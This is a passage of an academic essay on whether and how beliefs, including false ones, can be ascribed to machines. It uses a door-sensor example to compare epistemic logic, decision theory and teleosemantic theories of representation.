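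A translation is still easier to check than a belief relation drawn by hand, because it is a finite dictionary that engineers can write down before they run the system and compare with the wiring of the sensors. But the comparison relies on facts outside the machine's memory about the sensors and their purpose.

The best reply applies to agents whose programs contain explicit beliefs. The definition of SimpleAPL or AgentSpeak specifies which data structure is the belief base and how the program uses it to select actions. Alechina and Logan call their logic for SimpleAPL grounded because its models correspond to the language's rules for executing programs. Two analysts who inspect the same agent at the same moment should find the same formulas in its belief base, and neither has to decide what counts as a belief. This reply doesn't extend to systems with no declared belief store, such as trained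 neural networks.

Even for SimpleAPL, the language determines which formulas an agent believes but not what those formulas are about. Suppose we swap the names "room 1" and "room 2" throughout the vacuum cleaner's program, including its goals and initial beliefs. The vacuum cleaner will make the same movements, but when it is in the room on the left it will store "in room 2" instead of "in room 1". Every theorem about the old program has a counterpart for the new one with the names swapped, and nothing in the definition of the language makes either use of the names the correct one.

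This doesn't matter when we test whether a machine is sincere, because we can compare what it prints with what it has stored. If the door machine has "the door is closed" in its belief base and prints the same sentence, the two agree under any translation that treats them alike. The deceptive machine stores "the door is open" and prints the opposite, so the two disagree under any such translation. But to say that the honest machine is wrong in *r*₄, we also have to know that its record is about the door. The spelling of the record is weak evidence for this, since a programmer could have chosen any name. Better evidence would be that the record normally appears when the door is closed, and that the machine uses it to do things that make sense only if the door is closed.

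## Belief fixed by behaviour or function

If a machine's memory doesn't determine what its records are about, its interactions with the world may. We can look at what the machine does with a record, or at why it came to produce that record.

### McCarthy's conditions

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, when McCarthy's house became too hot upstairs, one possible diagnosis was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water.

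McCarthy writes B(*s*, *p*) for "the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*". The sentences belong to a language that we choose for our own convenience, and the machine need not store them. McCarthy thinks it impossible to define B once for all machines, and instead gives conditions for judging a proposed B for a particular machine:

- The beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of the others.
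- They change in a reasonable way. New beliefs follow from old ones, or come from observations or messages, and the whole set does not change too fast.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- Some of them express goals, and the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
- Sometimes they include beliefs about the machine's own beliefs.
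- They are economical. If two proposals explain the same behaviour and changes of state, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so stones have none.

A machine believes *p* in state *s* if *B*(*s*, *p*) is true for every reasonably good belief predicate *B*. A simple thermostat has three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. It has no belief about whether the heat is on.

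Saying that the honest door machine believes its reading easily meets the conditions. The machine designed to deceive, which prints "the door is closed" when the reading is "open", is harder. We could say that it believes the door is open and has a goal that involves lying. We could also say that it believes the door is closed and sincerely reports this, which seems simpler because it requires no such goal. But its sensor supplies the information that the door is open, and McCarthy wants beliefs about the environment to come from observation. He also prefers a B that covers a whole family of machines, and a rule that treats the same reading alike in both door machines makes the second one a liar. The conditions have no weights, so they don't settle the matter. The case for calling the machine a liar would be much stronger if, besides printing, it also drove through the doorway whenever the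 reading was "open".

McCarthy admits that nothing guarantees a unique B, but compares the task to solving a cryptogram. People don't prove that a cryptogram has only one solution, but they almost never find two different ones unless it is very short. He adds that if radically different ascriptions often worked equally well, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we say about our acquaintances. This argument is reassuring about people, because they do a great many things that an ascription has to fit. The door machine has only two readings and one sentence to print, so more than one ascription may fit it, as with a very short cryptogram.

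### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a related view in 1971. We can predict what a chess computer will do from its physics or its design, but it is usually easier to find the best move and assume the computer will play it. Dennett calls this third method the intentional stance. We treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, having beliefs is simply being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way.

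McCarthy relies less on behaviour. A belief may never show in behaviour, as when someone thinks you are thick-headed but is too polite to say so, and programmers can produce the same behaviour with different internal structures. His conditions therefore also apply to changes in the machine's internal state. Dennett accepts that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires might predict a system's behaviour equally well, in which case no deeper fact would make one of them correct.

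### Reading beliefs off choices

Decision theory makes the behavioural approach mathematical. In an essay written in 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed to measure a person's degrees of belief by the choices they would make, and Leonard Savage gave a full set of axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. An act *f* produces an outcome *f*(*s*) in each possible state *s* of the world. If P is the agent's probability and *u* its utility, which measures how much it values each outcome, then the expected utility of the act is

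Σₛ P(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)).

An observer who sees the agent's choices tries to find a P and a *u* for which the agent always chooses the act with the higher expected utility.

Suppose we mount the door sensor on a robot that can drive on or stop. It stops when the reading is "closed" and drives on when the reading is "open". Let stopping have utility 0. At least three interpretations fit the robot's behaviour.

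| Interpretation | Probability that the door is closed, given "closed" | Utility of driving into a closed door | Utility of driving through an open one | Expected utility of driving on after "closed" | After "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of doors are closed, and collisions are bad | 0.98 | −1 | 1 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 door in 100 is closed, and collisions are very bad | 0.33 | −10 | 1 | −2.64 | 1.00 |
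| The sensor is nearly always wrong, and collisions are good | 0.02 | 1 | −1 | −0.96 | 0.96 |

The first two rows use the priors of the two buildings, with a sensor that fails 2 per cent of the time. In all three rows, driving on has negative expected utility after "closed" and positive expected utility after "open", so the robot behaves identically. But when it stops, it is nearly sure that the door is closed in the first row, thinks the door is probably open in the second, and is nearly sure that the door is open in the third.

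More choices would help. We could see whether the robot prefers a certain collision to stopping, which would test the third interpretation, and how much it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the door is closed, which would separate the first two. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, only one probability measure fits them, together with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Several assumptions secure this uniqueness:

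- The agent can rank all acts, and any assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. One such act would take the robot safely through the doorway if the door is closed and make it collide with the door if it is open.
- The agent ranks outcomes in the same way whatever the state of the world (Savage's third axiom), and which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the prize (the fourth).
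- The states divide finely enough. If the agent prefers one act to another, it must be possible to divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's outcome on one of them would not reverse the preference (the sixth). Without this, a range of probabilities might fit. A model with only four runs cannot meet the condition, though we could add a long series of coin tosses to approximate it.

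Even these axioms do not fix a unique probability. Suppose the robot values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between $1 if the door is closed and $49 if it is open. This indifference fits a probability of 0.98 that the door is closed, because 0.98 × 1 = 0.02 × 49. But it also fits a probability of 1/2 if a dollar is worth 49 times as much to the robot when the door is closed. In general, we can multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and divide the utilities in each state by that state's number. All expected utilities then change by the same factor, so the choices stay the same. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only if we also require that the utility of an outcome not depend on the state. Ramsey needed a similar assumption and began with a proposition that was "ethically neutral", meaning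 that the agent did not care about its truth for its own sake.

These assumptions may be reasonable for a robot that an engineer has programmed to maximize a fixed utility function, and an observer can then infer its probabilities from its choices. But a machine that only prints sentences has no preferences about most of the acts that the theorem requires it to rank.

Under the simpler criterion in *Modeling Beliefs in Dynamic Systems* (Friedman, 1997), an agent believes φ if it acts as though φ is true. The robot in the table's second row would then believe that the door is closed, although it thinks the door is twice as likely to be open. That may be acceptable, since Friedman regards beliefs as consequences of assumptions that an agent makes because it cannot consider every possibility. But which actions count as acting as though the door is closed depends on what the agent wants, because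 a robot that wanted to collide with doors would act on the same belief by driving on.

The criterion can also distinguish a belief base from the rest of a machine's memory. Hadley (1989), in *The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI*, suggests that a stored sentence is in the belief base if the agent is willing to use it as a premise when planning, unless it wants to conceal its beliefs. He adds that the agent must then be able to interpret the sentence. Most AI work leaves interpretation to the system's users, which he considers inadequate for a general theory of belief.

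### Information that cannot be false

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed situated automata, an approach that gives a machine's states meaning without stored sentences or human interpreters. Rosenschein's *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (1985) analyses a machine's knowledge as a relation between its state and the state of its environment over time. In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, Kaelbling and Rosenschein say that a machine variable *x* carries the information that *p* in a world state *s* if *p* is true in every world state where *x* has the same value as in *s*.

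This is K applied to a single variable instead of a whole local state. It is useful in practice because designers can build machines that satisfy it. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) describes Ruler, a programming language in which the user writes rules for how the world behaves and selects the conditions to track. A compiler then produces a circuit that tracks those conditions. The circuit updates its state in constant time and does no logical reasoning while it runs.

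Goals come from the same definition. A designer gives the machine one fixed top-level goal, N, which Kaelbling and Rosenschein call Nirvana. The machine has *p* as a goal if it carries the information that *p* implies N. The designer specifies N and derives the other goals from the machine's information, whereas the decision theorist must infer probabilities and utilities together.

Information in this sense, like K, cannot be false. The amount of information also depends on what the designer can assume about the rest of the system. For example, the reading "closed" carries the information that the door is closed only if the designer rules out sensor failures.

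Rosenschein and Michal Irani later allowed the correlation between machine and environment to be probabilistic. This makes error possible but complicates the design of large machines, because a condition that is highly probable given the state of one component may be highly improbable given the other components as well. For example, a door is probably closed if a sensor reads "closed", but probably open if a warning light also shows a sensor fault. They therefore had designers state bounds on probabilities given only partial information about the machine's state.

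### Dretske's problem of misrepresentation

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with a similar notion, which he called indication. A state of type R indicates a condition C if C obtains and, assuming certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. Because a state cannot indicate a condition that does not obtain, a theory of belief that begins with indication has to explain how beliefs can be false.

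A state's causes are not enough to fix what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the case of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her state represents whatever causes it, it represents "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The door machine has the same problem, because its "closed" reading can come from a closed door and a working sensor or from an open door and a faulty one. This disjunction is exactly what the machine knows in the sense of K.

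Dretske's solution, proposed in 1986, is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Things do not always perform their functions, so a state can represent something that is not the case. Feser (2010) recounts Dretske's example of a doorbell that rings by itself because of a fault. As a natural sign, the ringing means only that current is flowing in the circuit. We wrongly take it to mean that someone has pressed the button, because doorbells have the function of indicating that.

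A doorbell gets its function from people, so Dretske looked for functions that arise without anyone's intentions. On his later account, which the philosopher Stephen Stich summarizes, an animal may have an internal state that indicates some condition but does not affect the animal's behaviour. If conditioning then makes the state cause a certain movement because it indicates that condition, indicating the condition becomes the state's function. The state now also helps to shape behaviour, so it counts as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

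### Content from selection

Teleosemantic theories explain what a mental state means in terms of its function. Most define a thing's function as the effect that earlier things of the same type were selected for. This allows for malfunction. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can no longer do so. Selection can occur through evolution or learning, and some versions also accept functions given by a designer.

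Ruth Millikan's version focuses on how an organism or machine uses a representation, which a producer makes and a consumer responds to. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of a species of monkey that runs into trees at one kind of call, looks up at another and looks down at a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because the responses are appropriate to those dangers. For Millikan, the content of a representation is, roughly, the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its function in what she calls the Normal way. The Normal way is how earlier consumers succeeded on the occasions that explain why consumers of that kind still exist.

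"Normal", with a capital N, does not mean usual, so an alarm call can represent a leopard even if most such calls are false, provided the true ones saved enough lives. But Dretske's definition requires a correlation without exceptions under the background conditions. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that its faults point towards a better theory.

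Karen Neander's version focuses on the system that produces a representation. A sensory state represents the condition that the system was selected to respond to by producing that state. The system also responds to intermediate causes, such as the light an object reflects, but Neander excludes these because it was selected to respond to them only as a means of responding to the object.

Suppose the door machine's sensor is a switch in the frame that closes when a magnet on the door comes near, and a controller turns on the heating when the reading is "closed". Manufacturers kept making this sensor because it responded to closed doors, and they kept the controller because heating a room with its door closed saves energy. On Neander's account, the reading "closed" represents that the door is closed, since the switch responds to the magnet only as a means of responding to the door. On Millikan's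 account, the reading represents what had to be true for the controller to save energy in the Normal way, which is also, at least roughly, that the door is closed.

In *r*₄, the door is open, but the reading still has the function of occurring when the door is closed, so the reading is false. This is so even though this particular reading has never occurred before. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) explains that an item can derive its function from the device that produces it, even when that device is working under abnormal conditions. The theory also distinguishes the two printing machines. If both use the same sensor for the same purpose, the reading "open" represents an open door in both, and the second machine prints the opposite of what its reading represents.

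Some theories would deny that such a simple machine represents anything. On Nicholas Shea's theory, a system represents something only if it produces its outcomes in response to a range of different inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also responds to light does, at least minimally. By this standard, the door machine would need a second kind of sensor to represent anything.

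Defining functions by their history also has some strange consequences. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that particles form by accident. Swampman has no history of selection, so on the standard theories he has no beliefs, although Davidson's friends would notice no difference. Millikan and Neander reply that we are wrong to think that Swampman would have beliefs, just as people before modern chemistry might have been wrong to think that something other than H₂O could be water. David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a claim about actual beliefs, so a merely possible exception does not refute it. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining functions by what would contribute to an organism's fitness, rather than by history. An accidentally assembled door machine raises the same question, but it seems easier to accept that the machine believes nothing.

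These theories also have difficulty allowing for a state that is always wrong. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) argues that our experiences of colour may misrepresent objects in the same way every time, and that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have trouble accommodating this. Suppose a factory wires a whole new line of door sensors backwards. Every reading is false if the designer's intention fixes the sensors' function, but if past success fixes it, the readings may represent nothing, because the sensors have never succeeded.

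### What the frog represents

The most familiar objection to teleosemantics is that functions do not determine a single content. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and in its natural surroundings most such things are flies. Its visual state might represent a fly, frog food, or something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet has made a mistake if the state represents a fly or frog food, but not if it represents something small, dark and moving. Fodor argued that if being a fly and being small and dark always went together, snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small dark things, so selection could not favour one description over the other. Even if the two properties sometimes occurred separately, the content would still be unsettled, because the frog's visual system was selected for a chain of effects: it responded to small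 dark things, which let the frog catch them, which fed it.

Neander replies that a frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected them for responding to it. She concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. It can still be false, as when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand. Millikan replies that the consumer needed food, so the state represents frog food.

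Millikan's and Neander's accounts each give a definite answer about what a state represents, but the answers conflict. An example from Paul Pietroski shows the difference. In a population of imaginary creatures called kimu, a mutation lets some of them detect red and enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's account, the relevant state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu may never have seen one. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. On Neander's account, the state represents red, which fits the kimu's behaviour better.

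For the door sensor, the candidate contents give different verdicts in different cases.

| Cause of the reading "closed" | "A magnet is near the switch" | "The door is closed" | "The doorway keeps the heat in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| an intact closed door | true | true | true |
| a closed door with a missing pane | true | true | false |
| an open door and a stuck switch | false | false | false |
| an open door and a stray magnet | true | false | false |

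Neander's theory supports the middle content, while Millikan's, applied strictly to the heating controller, points towards the last. When the switch is stuck, the reading is false on all three, so we can say the machine is wrong without choosing between them. The stray magnet is a harder case, and Dretske raised the same difficulty about bacteria that use tiny internal magnets to swim down into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet can draw them up to their deaths, but whether they have misrepresented anything depends on whether their magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud or just the local magnetic field. In 1986 he suggested that only a creature that could keep learning new ways to detect the same condition would represent that condition rather than its signals. This would rule out innate perception, and he later seems to have dropped the requirement.

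Some philosophers accept some indeterminacy. Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness and argues that human beliefs need not be indeterminate even if frogs' representations are. Others consider it more damaging. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argues that no informational or teleological theory yet picks out contents as fine-grained and determinate as we usually assume. For a machine, the damage depends on how the candidate contents differ. If nearly every error that matters counts as an error under all of them, as may be true for a door sensor, an engineer can accept several.

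### Normal conditions as the missing assumption

Teleosemantics may also supply something that the formal accounts of belief lack. What follows is an inference from combining the formal and philosophical works, whose arguments are separate.

Moses and Shoham define belief as K(A ⇒ φ) but leave open how to choose the assumption A. Let A be the statement that the machine's present reading arose under Normal conditions. These are the conditions under which earlier sensors of its kind did what led people or nature to keep them. A is then true in *r*₁ and false in *r*₄, so it gives the machine the same beliefs about the door as "the sensor works" did. This choice of A rules out the assumption "the sensor is faulty", because nobody kept making the sensor for what it did when it failed.

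This also deals with the porter who is instructed to close the door at night. The porter's obedience does not explain why door sensors succeeded in the past, so it is not one of the sensor's Normal conditions and gives the machine no beliefs about the door.

In *Covariance II*, a chapter about Fodor's theory, Robert Cummins doubts that anyone can spell out "ideal or optimal conditions" in naturalistic terms, that is, without relying on notions such as meaning. His objection would apply here, because the account would be circular if we could identify the sensor's ideal conditions only as those that make its readings true. The historical definition avoids this circularity by appealing to whatever explains the controller's past successes, such as keeping rooms warm cheaply.

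But K(A ⇒ φ) gives the machine too many beliefs. The sensor's past successes also depended on gravity and a steady power supply, so A implies that both are present, and the machine would believe this. Defenders of Millikan avoid a similar result by counting only conditions specific to the representation, which excludes those that are Normally present whether or not the representation occurs. The formal definition has no such restriction, because it closes belief under consequence.

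We could also use Normal conditions to order the runs. One run would be more normal than another if the Normal conditions that fail in it were a proper subset of those that fail in the other. Like the ordering of circuit faults by inclusion, this leaves some runs incomparable. If two door sensors disagree, we can't rank the run where the better one has failed against the run where the worse one has failed, so the machine has no belief about the door. The controller's history might let us rank them. If engineers kept a controller that followed the better sensor in such conflicts because this worked well, then it has a Normal way of operating when the worse sensor fails, and we can rank that failure as less abnormal.

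An ordering of this kind may disagree with the probabilities. In the second building, where closed doors are rare, the machine's degree of belief in what it prints is only 0.33, too low to count as belief. By its function, the machine does believe what it prints, because moving a sensor to a building with few closed doors does not change what earlier sensors were kept for. Its statement is therefore sincere on the functional account but insincere on the probabilistic one. The two accounts could agree if the machine were installed in a building where closed doors are more common.

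## How far machine states determine belief

The functional and probabilistic accounts disagree about the door machine in the second building, although both describe the same sensor, readings and four runs. Each account adds something different to the runs and readings. A short argument shows that, under certain assumptions, an account of fallible belief has to add something to them.

### Two orderings of the same runs

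If some local state of an agent in a system is compatible with at least two points, we can divide those points into two nonempty groups, *M*₁ and *M*₂, and build two models. In the first, the points in *M*₁ are all equally plausible and more plausible than any point in *M*₂. In the second, the two groups are swapped. Both models have the same runs, local states and basic facts, so the agent knows the same things about the world in each.

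In the first model, the agent believes whatever is true throughout *M*₁, and in the second, whatever is true throughout *M*₂. If it believes a statement in both, that statement is true at every point its local state leaves open, so the agent knows it. Apart from what the agent knows, the two models have no belief about the world in common. (Statements about the agent's own beliefs are a separate matter, since they can be true in one model and false in the other.)

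If *M*₁ contains *r*₁ and *M*₂ contains *r*₄ when the door machine reads "closed", the two models give it the same opposite beliefs as the two sets of arrows we drew by hand. Different priors can also give the machine opposite beliefs. If half of the doors are closed, a fault rate of 2 per cent gives the machine a degree of belief of 0.98 that the door is closed, while a rate of 98 per cent gives it 0.02.

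A definition of belief that uses only the runs and the indistinguishability relation gives the same result for both models, so it must be wrong about at least one. It also has to treat *r*₁ and *r*₄ alike, because exchanging them leaves the relation unchanged. If it counts neither run as possible, the machine believes everything, and if it counts both, belief is the same as knowledge.

The argument assumes the following:

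- The local state leaves something open. A machine whose local state settled every fact would have no errors to explain.
- The definition can check whether two local states are the same, but it cannot look inside them. Accounts of stored content do look inside, so they escape the argument, but they then need a translation.
- The definition gives no basic fact a special role. Once it may refer to "the sensor works", it can tell *r*₁ from *r*₄.
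- Any ordering or prior is admissible.

The last assumption is the easiest to question, because we could insist that all open possibilities are equally likely, but the result would then depend on how we divide them up, as it does with Chen and colleagues' counting method. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives the example of an object about which we know nothing. If "colourful" is the only property in our vocabulary, the object is colourful with probability 1/2. If we instead have "red", "blue" and "green", the probability is 7/8, because seven of the eight combinations include at least one colour.

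Halpern and Koller call a rule of inference representation independent if it gives the same conclusions after every change of vocabulary that adds no information. They prove that such a rule yields almost no conclusions from non-probabilistic information. It assigns an event probability 1 if the information implies the event and probability 0 if the information excludes it. Otherwise, it only places the probability somewhere between 0 and 1. For a machine that reads "closed", the list of runs neither implies nor excludes a closed door, so the rule gives no useful bound on the probability that the door is closed.

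Halpern and Koller also prove that no representation-independent rule can assume by default that unrelated facts are independent. The calculations for the two buildings needed such an assumption, that faults are as common with open doors as with closed ones. Halpern and Koller do not recommend giving up such rules. They suggest that the choice of a language itself carries a good deal of information. This seems right, but for the door machine, the modeller chooses the language.

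Logicians have met the same difficulty in a newer kind of model built from local states. Each local state is a corner, and a global state is a shape, such as a triangle, that joins one corner for each agent. An agent knows whatever is true in every shape that includes its current corner. The actual shape is always one of these, so everything the agent knows is true.

To allow for false beliefs, Bjorndahl and Sink (2025), in *A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes*, give each agent its own selection of shapes to take seriously. Two agents cannot share a selection, because each would then have to believe that the other's beliefs were all true. Bjorndahl and Sink also compare their proposal with several others:

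- One links each corner to another corner of the same agent, and the agent believes what it would know at the second corner. If we also require agents to believe what they know, the two corners have to be the same, and belief becomes knowledge.
- Another lets a shape include several corners of the same agent and treats shapes with fewer of them as more plausible. If every shape has exactly one corner for each agent, belief again becomes knowledge.

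More recently, *Unbelievably Complex* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) attaches to each corner a "direction" that selects the shapes and parts of shapes the agent considers there. All these proposals add something to the local states that the local states themselves do not determine.

### Defining knowledge from belief

Defining knowledge from belief is easier than defining belief from knowledge. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009) mainly address the former in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*. They assume that belief obeys KD45 and that agents believe what they know and know what they believe. If knowledge also obeys S5, only one knowledge relation fits a given belief relation. Two points are then indistinguishable exactly when some point is accessible from both under the belief relation.

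In the first set of arrows for the door machine, *r*₁ and *r*₄ both lead to *r*₁, and *r*₂ and *r*₃ both lead to *r*₃, so the arrows show which runs share a reading. We can recover the same grouping from any of the machine's nine possible belief relations. Each belief relation therefore determines the knowledge relation, but the knowledge relation is compatible with all nine.

Halpern and colleagues call this implicit definability. Explicit definability would require a formula that is equivalent to K*p* but mentions only belief, and they prove that no such formula exists. Their counterexample has three worlds, which we can describe as follows:

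- *w*₁: *p* is true, and the agent has a sensor that cannot fail.
- *w*₂: *p* is true, and the agent has a fallible sensor that is working.
- *w*₃: *p* is false, and the fallible sensor gives the same reading as in *w*₂.

The agent believes *p* in all three worlds but knows it only in *w*₁. But every formula about belief has the same truth value in *w*₁ as in *w*₂, so none of them can express this difference in knowledge.

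The results are reversed if knowledge obeys only S4.4, a logic slightly weaker than S5, or a still weaker logic. Knowledge is then reducible to belief, because all the axioms for knowledge follow if we define it as true belief. But the belief relation no longer determines the knowledge relation. If knowledge is true belief, the door machine knows in *r*₁ that the door is closed, and a lucky guess counts as knowledge too. Halpern and colleagues take this as a sign that none of these logics is the true logic of knowledge.

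They also answer the direct question by proving that KD45 belief is not definable from S5 knowledge, either explicitly or implicitly. Their proof uses four worlds that happen to match the door machine exactly. Suppose the language has only one basic fact that varies, "the door is closed". The machine never knows whether the door is closed, so adding K to the language does not distinguish any more runs. Formulas can pick out only all four runs, none of them, the two with a closed door (*r*₁ and *r*₂), or the two with an open door (*r*₃ and *r*₄). The runs in which the machine believes that the door is closed are *r*₁ and *r*₄, and no formula picks out that pair.

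Moses and Shoham's definition, K(A ⇒ φ), avoids this result by adding a second fact to the language. If A is "the sensor works", K(A ⇒ closed) is true in exactly *r*₁ and *r*₄. The theorem therefore shows only that their definition needs A, not that it fails.

### Whether knowledge is better off

Belief needs an extra ingredient, but Alechina and Logan argue that knowledge (K) is not properly grounded either. If an agent's local state occurs in only one global state, and only one global state can come next, the agent "knows" everything about the next state, because it has that local state at no other point. For example, if a model has a single run that includes the weather, a kitchen timer that never shows the same number twice "knows" whether it will be raining when it rings.

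Alechina and Logan object that an agent need not have any such knowledge, even if the whole system is deterministic. They also find the definition roundabout, because an agent's knowledge is supposed to depend on its local state, but to work it out we have to examine every global state in which that local state occurs.

The standard reply is that K measures how much information a state carries for an observer who knows the whole model. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write that the question of what it means for a processor to know a fact has no unique correct answer. Under their main definition, even a processor that registers nothing, and so cannot tell any two points apart, knows every fact that is true throughout the system.

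This reply works for the kitchen timer. Someone who knew that only one run was possible could look at the timer and work out whether it would rain. The conclusion is absurd because the model leaves out every other way the weather could turn out. If we add those runs, the timer no longer knows whether it will rain.

But accepting this reply also means accepting that K depends on the modeller's choice of runs, as we saw when deleting the faulty runs gave the door machine knowledge of the door. K also depends on what we count as the local state. Halpern and Moses mention a processor's complete history, its current state, the contents of its memory and the position of its program counter as reasonable options. A door machine that reads "open" and then "closed" still knows that it once read "open" if we use its complete history, but not if we use only its current reading.

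Machine states still determine knowledge more fully than belief, which requires both of these choices and a further one. A mistake in the choice of runs is also easier to find and guard against. If we observe the system doing something that no run in the model includes, we know the model is too small. If we are unsure whether to include a run, it is safer to include it, because extra runs can only reduce what an agent knows about basic facts.

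Neither point holds for a plausibility ordering. The ordering ranks runs by how surprising they are, so a surprising run does not contradict it. Adding a run can also reverse a belief. Suppose we add a run in which the door is open and a stray magnet causes the reading "closed", and we rank it as more plausible than *r*₁. A machine that reads "closed" then switches from believing that the door is closed to believing that it is open.

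However, knowledge is least useful in systems with faulty agents, which is where belief is needed most. *Communication Modalities* (2024) attributes the success of the standard definition of knowledge to its use in fault-free systems. The paper notes that when faulty agents can act differently from correct ones, it is unclear how an agent's knowledge and local state should reflect this. It therefore uses belief under an assumption.

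### Whether belief must obey KD45

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) reports that people have viewed KD45 as characterizing belief, but warns against taking axioms for granted. Closure under consequence, for example, implies under mild assumptions that an agent knows what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. It calls negative introspection the most debatable axiom for knowledge. Aucher finds no real consensus on any set of principles, even among computer scientists, who tend to choose axioms to suit the application.

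For machines, the answer depends on what B describes. If B describes what an observer can infer from a machine's local state, given an assumption or an ordering that depends only on that state, then both introspection axioms hold whatever the machine's program is. They hold for a thermostat as well as for a robot that can reason about itself.

If B instead describes what a machine has stored or can work out, each axiom is a claim about its program that may be false. *Model Checking Social Network Models* (2017) gives each agent in a social network a knowledge base. The paper assumes that agents are aware of what they know, so positive introspection holds. Negative introspection fails because an agent's knowledge base doesn't include what the agent does not know unless someone explicitly adds it. The resulting logic is KD4, which is KD45 without negative introspection.

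A different design can satisfy all the axioms. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes a system called RecToM, which constructs each character's perspective and counts the character as believing what that perspective supports. Distribution and consistency hold because the system reasons classically within a perspective. Both introspection axioms hold because constructing a character's perspective from within that perspective leaves it unchanged. The paper can therefore prove that belief obeys KD45, which most models stipulate.

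Some machines cannot obey KD45 at all. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) considers agents that can form sentences about themselves, including sentences that refer to their own truth or to the agent's belief in them. For these agents, distribution, positive introspection and the rule that agents believe all theorems are enough to derive Löb's theorem: if an agent believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true", then it believes φ. Adding the consistency axiom leads to a contradiction:

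1. By consistency, the agent does not believe a contradiction. This is equivalent to "if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true", because a contradiction is never true.
2. The statement in step 1 is a theorem, so the agent believes it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the agent believes a contradiction, which step 1 rules out.

The door machine avoids this problem because it cannot form such sentences. But if a machine can form them, and B is supposed to describe that machine's own reasoning, we have to give up at least one of these principles. According to the paper, Kraus and Lehmann's combined logic of knowledge and belief also "crashes".

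An agent may also have no attitude towards some statements. In *Unbelievably Complex*, Alice may stop considering any of Bob's local states after receiving inconsistent messages from him. Her beliefs about Bob are then undefined, so a statement such as "Alice believes that Bob's value is 1" is neither true nor false. The consistency axiom and both introspection axioms still hold for belief, in the sense that they are never false. This approach could suit a machine that has disconnected a sensor it now treats as unreliable.

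There is therefore no general reason to require every machine to satisfy KD45. Using it to describe the information in a local state is a harmless idealization, as long as nobody takes it to describe how the program reasons.

### Who supplies the extra ingredient

Friedman and Halpern treat a plausibility measure as subjective and part of the agent's epistemic state. Aucher says that epistemic logic usually takes the view of an external modeller with complete access to this state. No one has such access to a person's state, but an engineer can often read every bit of a machine's memory. Even then, the engineer will find a plausibility ordering there only if a programmer has stored one.

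If defining belief requires something beyond the machine's states, we can still ask whether the machine could ever discover that its beliefs were wrong. Halpern and Moses provide a test. They allow an agent's beliefs to be any set of formulas that depends only on the agent's history. An assignment of beliefs is internally knowledge consistent if there is a subset of the runs in which all the beliefs are true and every history the agent could have still occurs. The agent will never receive information that contradicts such an assignment.

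If the door machine believes its readings, its beliefs pass the test, because *r*₁ and *r*₃ include both readings and the beliefs are true in both runs. But the opposite beliefs also pass, using *r*₂ and *r*₄ instead. The machine cannot refute either "the sensor works" or "the sensor is faulty", so the test does not determine which one to assume.

A warning light for sensor faults, like the one above, would change this. The machine would fail the test if it still believed that its sensor worked while the light was on. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (2023) explains that agents in a network with byzantine failures can likewise sometimes find out that an assumption of correctness is false, but not that it is true.

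A machine with a long record of readings can test its prior only partly. In the second building, where 1 door in 100 is closed and the fault rate is 2 per cent, about 3 per cent of readings should be "closed". If the machine checked many doors and half of its readings were "closed", the prior would probably be wrong. But suppose that 99 doors in 100 were closed and the sensor was wrong 98 per cent of the time. The same proportion of readings would be "closed", because we have only exchanged the roles of open and closed doors. No number of readings could distinguish these two priors, so someone would have to look at the doors.

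The table compares the five ingredients. Its last column covers a single event in the second building, in which the door is open, the sensor is faulty, and the machine prints "the door is closed".

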